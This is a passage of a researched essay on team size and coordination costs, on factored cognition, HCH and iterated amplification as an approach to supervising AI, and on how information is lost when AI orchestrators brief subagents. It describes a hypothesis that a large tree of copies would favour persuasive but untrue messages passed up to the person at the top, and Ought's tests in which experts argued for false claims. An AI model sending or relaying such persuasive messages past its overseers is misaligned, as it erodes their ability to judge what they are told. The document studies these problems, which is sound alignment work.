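Here is their argument with invented numbers. Someone working alone produces 100 units. Every doubling of the team lets each member specialise more and produce 10 units extra, but dealing with each colleague costs one unit. Output per person is then

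$$100 + 10\log_2 n - (n-1),$$

which is highest, at about 125 units, in a team of 14. If better tools halve the cost of dealing with a colleague, the best size rises to about 29. It also rises to 29 if the gain from specialising doubles, which might happen as a field accumulates more knowledge than one person can learn.

### Do larger teams produce less per person?

Open-source software projects are a convenient place to study coordination costs because anyone can see who changed the code and when. A commit is a batch of changes that a programmer saves to the project's shared record.

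Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found that commits per person rose as more people were active, the opposite of what Brooks would have expected. They studied 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors, and compared the number of commits in each five-day window with the number of people active in it. Commits rose with the number of active people to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many people made about 2.5 times as many commits.

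Sornette and his co-authors suggested two explanations. One is that commits lead to more commits, for example when somebody fixes a bug in a colleague's code or builds on a new feature. The other is that a few people do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. In that case total output can grow faster than the group even though nobody becomes more productive by joining it. But prolific people don't seem to account for all of the growth. For the Apache Web Server project, the formula for the second explanation gives a power of about 1.09, but the measured power was 1.5.

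The same pattern can arise in a team that never changes size. Suppose a project has ten members. In a quiet week, two of them make two commits each. In a busy week before a release, eight of them make five each. The busy week has four times as many active members as the quiet one and ten times as many commits.

Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, disagreed with the result. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling on a rope each pulled less hard in larger groups. Scholtes and his co-authors studied 58 popular projects, each with at least 50 developers over its history. They objected to counting commits, which vary enormously in size and tend to be smaller in large teams. Instead, they counted the characters people inserted, deleted or replaced each week, and defined the team as everyone who had made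 a commit in the past 295 days.

By this measure, a team twice as large had about 22% less output per active developer, but team size explained only 8% of the variation. The analysis of individual projects divided output by the size of the whole team, so a person who corrected one typo in January still lowered the average in September. Leaving out everyone who had contributed only once didn't change the overall result.

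Maillart and Sornette (2016) replied in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* that the two groups had studied different kinds of project. Of the 164 projects in the earlier study, 134 had fewer than 50 developers. Output grew faster than headcount only up to about 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and Maillart and Sornette accepted that output per head might fall in larger projects.

Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this reply by applying both methods to both sets of projects. They also corrected what they thought was a bias in each method. The table shows how many projects had output that grew more than proportionally with the number of people:

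| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, corrected | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, corrected | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The results depended somewhat on the choice of projects and far more on the choice of method. Sornette's team averaged only the periods in which the relation between people and output was statistically clear, which tended to exclude periods when extra people made little difference. Scholtes's team included the beginning of each project, when one or two people often upload a lot of code they wrote earlier. This made small teams look extremely productive, so Gut and Goldman dropped the first 330 days.

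The original studies differed by 99 percentage points in the share of projects that showed more-than-proportional growth. With both corrections made and both methods applied to all the projects, the gap was still about 49 points. Some of the remaining gap may come from how each team defined size. Sornette's method mostly compares busy weeks with quiet ones, while Scholtes's compares times when a project had more or fewer members. Scholtes's approach therefore seems more relevant to a manager considering a new hire, despite its faults.

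### How much less?

The most useful estimate comes from *Big Data = Big Insights?*, a larger study by a group that included all three researchers behind *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) selected 201 projects on the hosting site GitHub so that small, medium and large teams, with up to 1,711 members, were all well represented. They removed unusually large and small commits and tried eight measures of output, from the number of commits to the complexity of the code.

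Output per person fell with team size in all eight cases. A team twice as large produced an estimated 13% to 21% less per person. Adjusting for how many colleagues' code each person edited, and how much of their editing was of other people's code, increases the estimated drop to 22% to 30%. The adjusted figures are harder to interpret because someone who writes more code will naturally edit the code of more colleagues.

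Even if output per person drops 21% when a team doubles in size, total output rises by 58%. In the first table, by contrast, going from 25 people to 50 eliminated nearly all the output. The drop is also a weaker effect than Brooks's law, under which adding people to a late project delays it further. The study compared teams over periods of 42 weeks, so it doesn't show what happens in the first month after somebody joins.

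The costs may have stayed moderate because each person in a large team worked with a limited number of colleagues. In the records, people in larger teams edited the code of more colleagues, but only up to a team size of about 50. Above that, the number was roughly the same regardless of team size. If each person deals with a fixed number of others, the total number of links grows in proportion to the team, much as in a hierarchy. Scholtes and colleagues likewise concluded that the fall in productivity was probably related to how quickly these links multiplied as a project grew.

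They also describe an earlier study by Adams and colleagues that found three stages. Teams of fewer than ten developers all spent a similar amount of effort on coordination. In somewhat larger teams, this effort grew more slowly than the number of people, probably because the teams had divided into modules. Past a critical size, the effort rose steeply.

How evenly people share the work may also matter. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Murić and colleagues of GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors. The study calculated each team's effective size by weighting members according to how much they did. A team of five has an effective size of 2.2 if one member does 80% of the work and the others do 5% each. Teams with a smaller effective size were more productive, which fits Mills's idea of a surgeon with assistants.

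Open-source contributors choose their own tasks and can leave when they like, so these results may not carry over to companies. The evidence from industry is mixed. Scholtes and colleagues cite a study of more than 4,000 industrial projects in which doubling the team did not halve the time required. But Gut and Goldman review a study that used another industrial data set and mostly found no clear effect of scale in either direction.

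Another weakness of all these studies is that managers and volunteers don't join projects at random, so a large team may produce less per person because its project is harder. Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) avoided this problem in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, an experiment in which 47 teams of between 1 and 32 people mapped a crisis online. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, partly because they chose easier and less productive subtasks. But they collaborated more as teams got larger, and the largest teams still did better than the same number of people working separately.

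### Does communication follow the structure of the product?

If people can keep in touch with only a limited number of colleagues, it matters which ones they choose. According to the mirroring hypothesis, people tend to talk to each other when their parts of the product depend on each other. In the tea shop, for instance, the person writing the payment code would talk often to the person writing the refund code, and rarely to the packaging designer.

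Lyra Colfer and Carliss Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of this in *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (2016). They found the pattern in most cases, but less often in open collaborative projects than inside companies. They explained it as a way to save attention, since people can ignore parts of the work that don't affect their own.

Other research suggests that communication helps when the work requires it. Scholtes and colleagues cite studies by Cataldo and Herbsleb in which software teams were less productive when people didn't coordinate on parts that depended on each other. Gote and colleagues found lower output per person in teams that spent more time editing other people's code. They suggest dividing the code carefully into modules for separate teams, although difficult code may simply need more people to work on it.

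Open-source projects can depart from the pattern because their members share a record of the current state of the work, which replaces some of the conversation they would otherwise need. Two programmers in different countries can change closely related code without a meeting if each can see the other's changes immediately and run tests to check whether the parts still work together.

Companies may also do well to depart from it when technology is changing quickly. If engineers know only about the parts they make, they may not notice when a new material or method creates a dependency that the old division of work didn't allow for. Colfer and Baldwin therefore recommend that such companies know about more than they make. An aircraft manufacturer that buys its engines from a supplier, for example, should still employ people who understand engines, because a larger engine may no longer fit under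 the wing.

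## Can hard thinking be cut into pieces that need no background?

Even in a large team, everyone usually knows what the project is for. An engineer who designs aircraft doors picks up a lot about the aircraft from months of working among people who talk about it. Some AI researchers have proposed dividing work much further, so that each person spends a few minutes on one small question and never sees the whole problem.

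*Factored Cognition*, an introduction by the non-profit research lab Ought, begins with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. That is enough time to look up a fact or do a calculation, but not to learn a branch of physics you have never heard of. Now suppose you can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer immediately. Each copy can call on 100 more copies, and so on.

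The factored cognition hypothesis is that a group like this can solve hard intellectual problems. Someone who knows nothing about the larger problem must be able to do each piece. Nobody has more than 15 minutes to understand anything, however many layers of copies there are. You and one layer have about 25 hours of thinking time between you, and with three layers the total is 252,525 hours, or about 126 years of full-time work.

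### Training an AI on short pieces of thinking

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a version of this tree with no depth limit, called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person named Hugh can ask a machine questions, and it gives exactly the answers Hugh would give if he also had the machine. To work out 37 × 46, Hugh might ask the machine for 30 × 46 and 7 × 46, then add 1,380 and 322. Each branch of the tree ends at a question Hugh can answer alone. If he passed on every question unchanged, none would ever be answered.

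Nobody can build HCH, but an AI that imitates people could approximate it. Proponents hope to train an AI on short pieces of thinking and then have many copies work together on harder questions, because a company can record thousands of examples of what someone does in 15 minutes but hardly any of what someone does in ten years. People may also find it easier to trust a system if each step resembles what a careful person would do.

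Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this into a training method, iterated amplification:

1. A person receives a question, splits it into subquestions and gives these to copies of the current model.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer to the original question.
3. The model trains to give that combined answer directly.
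4. The person repeats the process with the improved model, which can now handle harder subquestions.

The trained model doesn't keep the tree, and may learn to answer by considering the problem as a whole, so the method can work even when splitting questions is very inefficient. If ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the model can still learn from them. But if splitting a question doesn't help at all, training on it stops making progress, so the method depends on the factored cognition hypothesis.

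Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle. One asks where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle many times. If $\sigma(x)$ is the new position of an item that started at $x$, then its position after eight shuffles is

$$\sigma^8(x) = \sigma^4(\sigma^4(x)).$$

A copy with this question can ask where position $x$ leads after four shuffles, and then where the resulting position leads after four more. Neither subquestion needs any explanation. The model learned each kind of puzzle from 6,000 to 24,000 requests for help with splitting, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, and the paper acknowledges that its experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

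Ought's researchers considered problems from halfway through a maths textbook especially hard to split. By that point, a student has solved many easier problems and developed concepts and hunches. In the tree, somebody would have to write all of this down in pieces that newcomers could use, and the researchers weren't sure how.

Intuitions about this differ widely. A reader of Christiano's proposal asked what a tree of ten levels could do if each person had a day and could ask ten questions. The tree would contain about three million years of work, but everyone in it would be new to the problem. Someone guessed in reply that a tree starting without calculus could get to roughly general relativity. The reader doubted this, because a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

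### Programmers in relay

In late 2018 Ought tried a simple version with people, called Relay. Programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually require writing a program. One puzzle asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and then left, and another took over the notes and code. Ought estimated that one of its players, working alone, would need 20 to 90 minutes for such a puzzle.

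In total, 103 programmers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours and solved four. Ought estimated that people working alone would have needed between 13 and 60 hours to solve all 40.

Ought warned that this was not a rigorous comparison, since no group solved the same problems alone and the players were new to the method. Fifteen of the 40 problems had chains of five people or fewer, so they received at most 50 minutes each. Ought concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are "probably" less efficient on puzzles like these.

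The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem without solving it. They had to count numbers in which neighbouring digits differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears. Their program tracked which digits had appeared, but one line marked the first digit as missing, so it would have left out 9876543210, whose only 9 is at the start. The mistake was still there at the end of the chain. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the code, and each player's ten minutes were too short for that.

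Hand-overs worked best when the notes gave a clear next step. One player recalled a problem that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a newcomer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. At other times the same player opened a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but didn't suggest what to do next, and reading it took the whole turn. Some players began to label their notes so that others could skip parts, or spent their turns tidying up.

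A player who was given a good next step didn't have to understand the problem, but someone had to understand it well enough to find that step, and in a relay that person also had only ten minutes.

Ought's other experiments used an app called Mosaic, which arranged the work in a tree instead of a line. In its report on the second half of 2018, Ought described seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, mostly on reading-comprehension questions from a US university entrance test. Participants generally had 90 seconds for each piece. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up this way, or 6 to 24 times as long.

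The participants also needed common rules, such as whether to use all their time or hand some back, but they had not yet agreed on them by the end of the year. Ought believed that the participants could learn to solve the questions reliably with more practice and time, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

Iterated amplification could still work with even a 24-fold slowdown, because it needs the tree only for training. The 41-player chain is more worrying because the extra hours did not lead to an answer.

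### Judging an argument one step at a time

Checking an argument might be easier to divide up than searching for an answer. In January 2020 Ought tested this with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An "expert", Ought's term for someone who had read a whole review, wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." Experts chose only claims that they were at least 90% sure were true or at least 90% sure were false.

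The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false. In the fullest version, a few subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert picked out quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who hadn't read the review saw one step at a time. Some estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true given its quotations, and others estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. An argument passed only if every step passed.

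Ought analysed arguments about 49 reviews and collected 2,722 judgments, some of them on simpler versions of the arguments. Judges who saw no argument couldn't tell true claims from false ones. With the fullest version, the best result was 69% correct, and 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones passed. Rejecting every claim would have been 51% correct.

But the researchers reached 69% by choosing how to combine the judgments after seeing them. At least four people judged each step, and they often disagreed widely. Ought had to decide how sceptical a judge to listen to, and how high that judge's estimate had to be for the step to pass. The results depended heavily on both choices:

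| A step passes if | Share of passed claims that were true | Share of true claims that passed | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most sceptical estimate is above 23% | 91% | 42% | 69% |
| The most sceptical estimate is above 29% | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| A fairly sceptical estimate (25th percentile) is above 50% | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| The middle estimate is above 75% | 60% | 25% | 55% |

The best settings might well have been different for a new set of reviews, so 69% is probably too high. The study also couldn't show whether the fullest arguments worked better than simpler ones that supported the main claim directly with quotations.

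Ought expected deeper trees to work better, but the rule that every step must pass makes that difficult. The fullest arguments had about four steps on average. If judges accept a sound step 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all four steps of a sound argument pass only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of the time. If every claim rests on three others, an argument with five levels has 121 steps, and judges would have to accept 99.4% of sound steps for half of the sound arguments to pass. Smaller steps should be easier to judge, but they would have to be much easier to make up for there being so many more of them.

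The judges' most instructive mistakes came from quotations that meant something different in the full review. One false claim was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". The expert quoted the reviewer calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". Judges could easily take "kids" and "brats" to mean teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties, partly because one activist was a college graduate.

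If $q$ is the quotation and $t$ the full text, Ought describes such cases as

$$P(\text{claim} \mid q) > 0.6 \quad \text{but} \quad P(\text{claim} \mid q, t) < 0.1.$$

In some cases, a rebuttal of 300 characters instead of the usual 200 would have been enough. In others, the clues were scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short passage contained enough of them. There may be no short message that settles the question in those cases, as with the two clerks who want to know whether their lists overlap.

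True claims had the same problem. One review praised a film by describing how its heroine meets a racist at work, gets stuck in traffic and has the plot of her new book spoiled by a stranger. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but a reader can't tell much about the film's quality from any single sentence.

Judges also often failed to notice that an argument had a gap, but this mistake has an easier remedy. In one example, a reviewer was glad that a film was spreading despite a ban in China, and the false claim was that the film's political statement was the reason. The second expert could respond only with quotations, and so could not point out that evidence was missing. Letting the expert explain the gap might have been enough.

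### When somebody fixes the steps in advance

Companies that hire strangers online for small tasks have long faced a similar problem. They often use a workflow, a fixed series of steps in which each worker passes a result to the next. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argued in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that such workflows hold back complex work.

According to 1Cademy's research summary, *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, the workers thought about their own step instead of the final product. Even when they saw a better way to do the job, the workflow kept them from switching to it. 1Cademy adds that if one worker dropped out, everyone further down the line had to wait for a replacement. Workers on early steps could also make decisions that didn't suit the later steps, because they rarely talked to the people doing them. Teams whose members had roles and worked at the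 same time dealt with surprises more easily.

In *Flash Organizations*, the same three researchers and their colleagues (Valentine, Retelny et al.) had written that workflows of tiny tasks suit only goals simple and modular enough to plan entirely in advance. As an alternative, they organised online workers into roles, teams and hierarchies that could change during the project.

Christiano's tree is more flexible than a workflow, since each person decides how to split a question after seeing it. But two people who receive different subquestions can't talk to each other. If one discovers that the original question is based on a mistake, they have to report it up to somebody who handles both parts, who then passes it back down, possibly to new people.

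### Do organisations fail because people want different things?

Wentworth, who called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy", had considered it hopeless since 2019. He explained why in a 2022 essay that he described as a deliberately one-sided rant. He thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know how badly people split up intellectual problems.

He used Relay as evidence. A participant had told him that players kept repeating each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the problem alone in one turn. If that was typical, even some of the successes weren't examples of factored cognition. But Ought's records include a puzzle, "Prize Strings", in which players built on earlier work and got the right answer.

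The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who was more hopeful about HCH, also expected Relay to go badly. Before anyone had played, he predicted that one of the harder problems would take more than 50 times as long as one person would need, and that a player might solve an easier one by ignoring the notes. He would have been much more optimistic with 30 minutes per turn. Both expected Relay to fail, so its outcome is little evidence about which of the two was right.

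Wentworth also drew evidence from ordinary business. A business owner who knows contract law will usually write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. He had seen the same advantage in product designers who could also program. He argued that people have had good reason to solve this problem for centuries and still have no general solution.

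His opponents replied that HCH differs from a real organisation. Christiano and colleagues had already argued that copies of one model are easier to coordinate than people, partly because they have no office politics or conflicting preferences. The cryptographer Wei Dai added that economists' explanations of why companies exist, and why markets are inefficient, all assume that people have different interests. Without that assumption, he argued, most of the inefficiencies in those economic models would disappear. If so, the failures of real bureaucracies are poor evidence against a tree of copies that all want the same thing.

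Wentworth answered that most bureaucrats are decent people trying to help. He had worked at several startups with about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. He thought a major cause was the difficulty of credit assignment, or working out which contributions made a result better or worse. If the tea shop's sales fall after the redesign, the developer may not know whether to blame the page, the payment code or the email, even if everyone is honest.

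Prices can help with this, and Wentworth thought they would be useful even among people who share a goal. Another commenter gave an example from a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted each other to be honest, but still spent hours each week negotiating what everyone could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus, and the arguments nearly stopped.

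Wei Dai agreed that prices carry information, but pointed out that people with different interests also have a reason to distort them. He added that finding out the costs and benefits of each action might take a lot of work but not be an obstacle for HCH, which has unlimited free labour.

The experiments support Wentworth on one point, that coordination can be hard even without conflicting interests. The volunteers in Relay and Mosaic had little reason to work against each other, but they still repeated work, lost track of the problem and struggled to agree on rules. Conflicting interests probably make coordination worse.

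Wentworth also feared that a large tree would select for persuasive messages. Someone near the bottom might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the reply is convincing, each person above may pass it on, whether or not it is true.

Suppose one copy in 10,000 sends up such a message in the tree with three layers and a million copies at the bottom. Each of these 100 messages has to get past two people to reach the top. If half are persuasive and get past each person 90% of the time, while the other half are clumsy and get past each person 10% of the time, the person at the top sees about 40 persuasive messages and hardly any clumsy ones. This happens even though nobody in the tree meant any harm.

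The film-review study tested this danger on a small scale by having experts make the best case they could for claims they knew to be false. Judges tended to believe what they read, and even for false claims, most average estimates were above 50%. Relying on the most sceptical judge screened out all but one of the false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones.

Wentworth was most convinced by Shah's reply that an organisation has to teach its procedures to every new employee, whereas an AI developer can teach them to one model and copy it. Giving 1,000 people a 40-hour course takes 40,000 hours, but giving it to one model and making 1,000 copies takes 40 hours, or 2.4 minutes per copy. Developers could therefore use much more elaborate procedures than any company could. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if HCH depended on it, researchers should already be testing such procedures on people.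 Neither Relay nor Mosaic tested such procedures with a well-practised team.

### If companies gain from dividing work, why not HCH?

Several commenters thought Wentworth had overlooked the obvious fact that companies divide work and achieve things no individual could. One pointed out that nearly all the startups backed by the investor Y Combinator that sold for more than $100 million had over 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success often leads to hiring, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.

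Another commenter guessed from experience that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so doubling the team makes it about 41% faster. The studies of open-source projects found a slightly larger gain in output, of 58% or more.

But Wentworth's claim was narrower. He agreed that assembly lines and markets divide work well, and even thought that a small team of copies of himself would do much better than he could alone. He doubted that people could split every part of a hard problem, as researchers would have to do if they relied on HCH to make advanced AI safe. If each subproblem has an independent 99% chance of being splittable, there is only a 37% chance that all 100 subproblems in a project can be split. A project can sometimes work around a subproblem that can't be split, so its true odds of success may be better.

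For HCH, how much of a project each person understands matters more than how many people work on it. An engineer in the discussion said that ten people can design a better device than one, but that in the engineer's experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their knowledge of the project overlaps heavily. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change the software, and somebody has to know enough about both to notice. The engineer thought that replacing the ten with 100 people who each spend a tenth of the time would ruin the project.

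The companies' success shows that people can divide work and still gain. It doesn't show how short each person's involvement can be, and in HCH it is extremely short. Relay is more relevant to that question, despite its faults, because its ten-minute limit often left players no time to build such overlap.

### Language models as the workers

Language models are more like Christiano's copies than volunteers are, because a researcher can run the same model on every piece. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole books this way. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book.

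The pieces still needed some background. A passage late in a novel makes little sense to a reader who has missed the beginning, so Wu and colleagues also gave the model its own summaries of earlier parts. They tried giving it the earlier text itself, but this worked less well; GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

Only about 5% of the books received a summary as good as a human-written one. The summaries often left out important details or missed the broader context. An early version of the model, summarizing Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, wrote that Obama "introduces Laura", who has cancer, without saying who she was or why she mattered. A person who had read the whole book would presumably have explained this or left her out.

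Splitting the task did make training much cheaper, because people could judge a summary of one section without reading the entire book. Collecting each judgment on a whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

Later studies suggest that models do well on small pieces if somebody has found the right ones. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compares nine models, from a very small one to one of the most capable, and reports that they all scored the same on the subtasks, so the cheapest would do. Stronger models still did better on the one task the researchers didn't manage to split.

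Leaving out background can even help. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) describes a system that stores its notes in blocks and loads only the block a model needs for its next instruction. The system failed less often this way than when the model saw all the notes at every step. Gains elsewhere have been modest. In *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts* (2026), a method that first decides whether a problem is worth splitting raised the share of maths problems solved by three small models by between 1.4 and 2.2 percentage points.

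Good ways to split a task are still hard to find. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (2025) notes that people and agents usually rely on rules of thumb. It proposes rewriting a task as a set of logical constraints, measuring how complex they are and splitting them where that reduces complexity the most. Agents did considerably better on logic puzzles and database questions when they followed these splits. But some requests, such as making a page friendlier, have no obvious translation into logical constraints.

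*Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) tested an agent that splits tasks into very small pieces. It outperformed a simpler method on all four benchmarks, even when both used the same number of tokens. But the agent had worked examples of how to split tasks, and without them its scores fell by 70% on average. The models seemed to be imitating the examples rather than working out where to divide a problem. Someone who understands a new kind of task may therefore have to write the examples first.

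## What is lost when one AI agent briefs another?

A new employee can overhear conversations and put questions to colleagues, but a subagent usually starts with little more than what the orchestrator has written down for it. Suppose the tea shop's owner asks an AI agent to add gift cards to the checkout page. One delegation within that job might go like this:

1. The orchestrator writes a prompt, such as "Find out whether our payment company can refund money to a gift card."
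2. A subagent starts with that prompt, and perhaps the project's standing instructions, in an otherwise empty context window.
3. The subagent searches the payment company's manual, opens several wrong pages and eventually finds the answer.
4. It writes a short report. The orchestrator receives the report but never sees the search.

If a subagent reads 40,000 tokens of manuals and reports back in 200, three such tasks add 600 tokens to the orchestrator's context window instead of 120,000. This helps because models tend to make worse decisions as irrelevant text accumulates, even when the window is far from full. The subagent also benefits because it can answer a question about refunds without reading about the page's layout.

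In *RobotUse*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) measured how much delegation reduces token use in an AI system that controls a robot arm. The main agent chooses each subgoal, such as putting a box on a shelf. A subagent studies the camera images, picks a grip and corrects it when it fails. It then reports the outcome, the reason for it, what it changed, and anything unresolved. When a single agent did all this work in one conversation, it used 4.9 times as many tokens. It also succeeded in 40.8% of 120 simulated attempts, compared with 45.0% for the divided system. The difference is only five attempts, so the short reports may not have improved the robot's work, but there is no sign that they harmed it.

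*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) instead describes delegation as shortening the longest context that any one window has to hold but raising the total number of tokens, because each brief repeats things the main agent already has in its window. Both accounts can be right. A model processes its whole conversation again at every step, so 120,000 tokens of manuals would add 2.4 million tokens of reading over the next 20 steps, far more than a few repeated briefs would add. If the job is nearly finished, the repetition may add more tokens than delegation saves.

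Delegation saves context by leaving information out, but the orchestrator's brief may omit something the subagent needs, and the subagent's report may omit something the orchestrator needs. If the subagent doesn't report something it worked out, the orchestrator is no better off than if nobody had done that work. The software around the agents can also lose information. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) describes software that shortens a long search result before the model reads it, drops the older turns of a conversation, or stops a subagent at its limit before it has finished.

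### Looking up facts through an intermediary

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested delegation on work that looks ideal for it. Each question required several unrelated facts, so no subagent needed another's answer. The four sets of questions covered the release years of five books, the ages at which people won a Nobel Prize, the economic growth of four countries, and the launch years of four products.

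Each set mixed facts from before the models' training cutoff, the date their training data end, with newer facts that the models had to look up. Most of the questions about books and Nobel winners concerned older facts, while the other two sets were evenly split. The study tested GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-OSS from OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a small Qwen model. All four were more than a year old when the study appeared. The orchestrator and subagents always ran on the same model, and only the subagents could search the web.

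| Set-up | Share of older facts correct | Share of newer facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| One model without web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| One agent that searches for itself | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| An orchestrator that may delegate | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| An orchestrator that must delegate | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Requiring delegation made no difference to scores on older facts but lowered them by nine percentage points on newer ones, even though the delegated set-ups had a larger allowance. For five books, the subagents together could make up to 20 searches and open 30 pages, while the single agent could make 10 searches and open 15 pages.

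The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5's score fell from 0.91 to 0.60 on new books and from 0.89 to 0.35 on recent economic growth. These two of the 16 combinations of model and question set account for more than half of the average nine-point drop. The Qwen model, the weakest at searching on its own, did better with compulsory delegation in six of eight conditions. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, found a similar split on longer office tasks. Delegation improved the results of most of the freely downloadable models they tested, but the two closed models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, did worse with it and cost more.

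The wording of the instructions may have put the subagents at a disadvantage. Stojanovska's team told the single agent to search if it didn't know an answer, but told the subagents to use their tools "judiciously". This probably isn't the main reason for the drop in accuracy, because GPT-5, which lost the most accuracy on newer facts, also had the largest increase in searching on those facts when it delegated.

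### How a question changes on the way

Stojanovska and colleagues found that orchestrators often added details to the brief that weren't in the user's question, such as an author's name or whether a title was a book or a film. These details were mostly useful for older books. When GPT-5 had to delegate, 93% of the descriptions it added for older books, such as "novel", were correct, compared with only 6% for new books that weren't in its training data.

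In one case, a user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its subagent about a song of the same name by the band Lord Huron. The subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song, so the user received the wrong year.

The user's question was part of the problem, since it seems to have asked for the "release year" of each listed title without saying they were books. But the single agent received the same question and usually answered correctly. It guessed wrong less often, and when it did, it could see both its guess and the search results that contradicted it. A subagent can't tell which words in its brief came from the user and which were the orchestrator's guess. In one brief, the orchestrator asked about a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is really a 2026 novel. The subagent came across the novel three times in its search results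 but still answered 1913, and the orchestrator passed that on to the user.

The reports also left things out. Websites blocked access to 13% to 20% of the pages that agents tried to open. Single agents still got 73% of the affected facts right, compared with 54% when delegation was compulsory. A single agent encounters the block directly, so it can try another site. In one run, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocks automated visitors. The subagent's report didn't mention the block, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

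Some orchestrators also rejected correct answers. A subagent running on GPT-OSS correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator recalled 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Orchestrators challenged no more than 0.3% of correct answers. More often, they gave a subagent the same question again, as they did after 8.8% of correct answers about newer facts. Repeating a question wastes work but doesn't necessarily cause a mistake, so the false details and missing failure reports probably did more damage.

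### A missing field name

A brief can also fail by leaving out one short, arbitrary fact. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur et al., 2026), models build AI agents for simulated businesses, such as one that checks customer-facing documents against company policy. In the researchers' own harness, an orchestrator interviews a simulated customer and delegates the programming to a subagent. The subagent sees only what the orchestrator writes in two text boxes, one for the task and one for the context.

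The finished agent receives a document's contents in a field called "file_data", and a program that looks under any other name finds nothing. The orchestrator's instructions included the name, so the researchers could check whether it reached the programmer. In 29 of 292 attempts ("builds") by seven models, or about 10%, the orchestrator left the name out of every brief and the resulting program never used it.

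In one such build, Claude Opus 4.8 told its subagent that the document's text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent wrote a program that tried three plausible names for the input, all wrong, so the finished agent never saw the contract it was supposed to review.

Of the 29 losses, 24 were in the policy-checking task, compliance review. Four of the seven tasks had no attached documents, so they had no such name to lose. Of the other three, a task about customer calls included the instruction "decode file_data to read the transcript" in its description, and only one of its 42 builds lost the name. The compliance review description had no section on input format, so the name appeared only in the orchestrator's general instructions, and 24 of 42 builds lost it. Orchestrators were apparently much more likely to pass the name on when it was in the task description.

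The brief had to contain the exact name, because a programmer can't work from a paraphrase like "the file's contents". Parnas would have put the name in the interface, where everyone who needed it could look it up. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, two of the strongest models, never lost the name in 18 builds each, while GPT-OSS lost it in eight of 18. Compliance builds without the name scored 0.18 on average, and those with it scored 0.44, but weaker models lost the name more often and would probably have scored lower anyway.

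The true rate of loss is probably higher than 10%, because the researchers could search a program for a field name but not for a customer's preference that the orchestrator had omitted. They also counted a build as a programming error, rather than a loss, if the orchestrator supplied the name only after the subagent had written the code.

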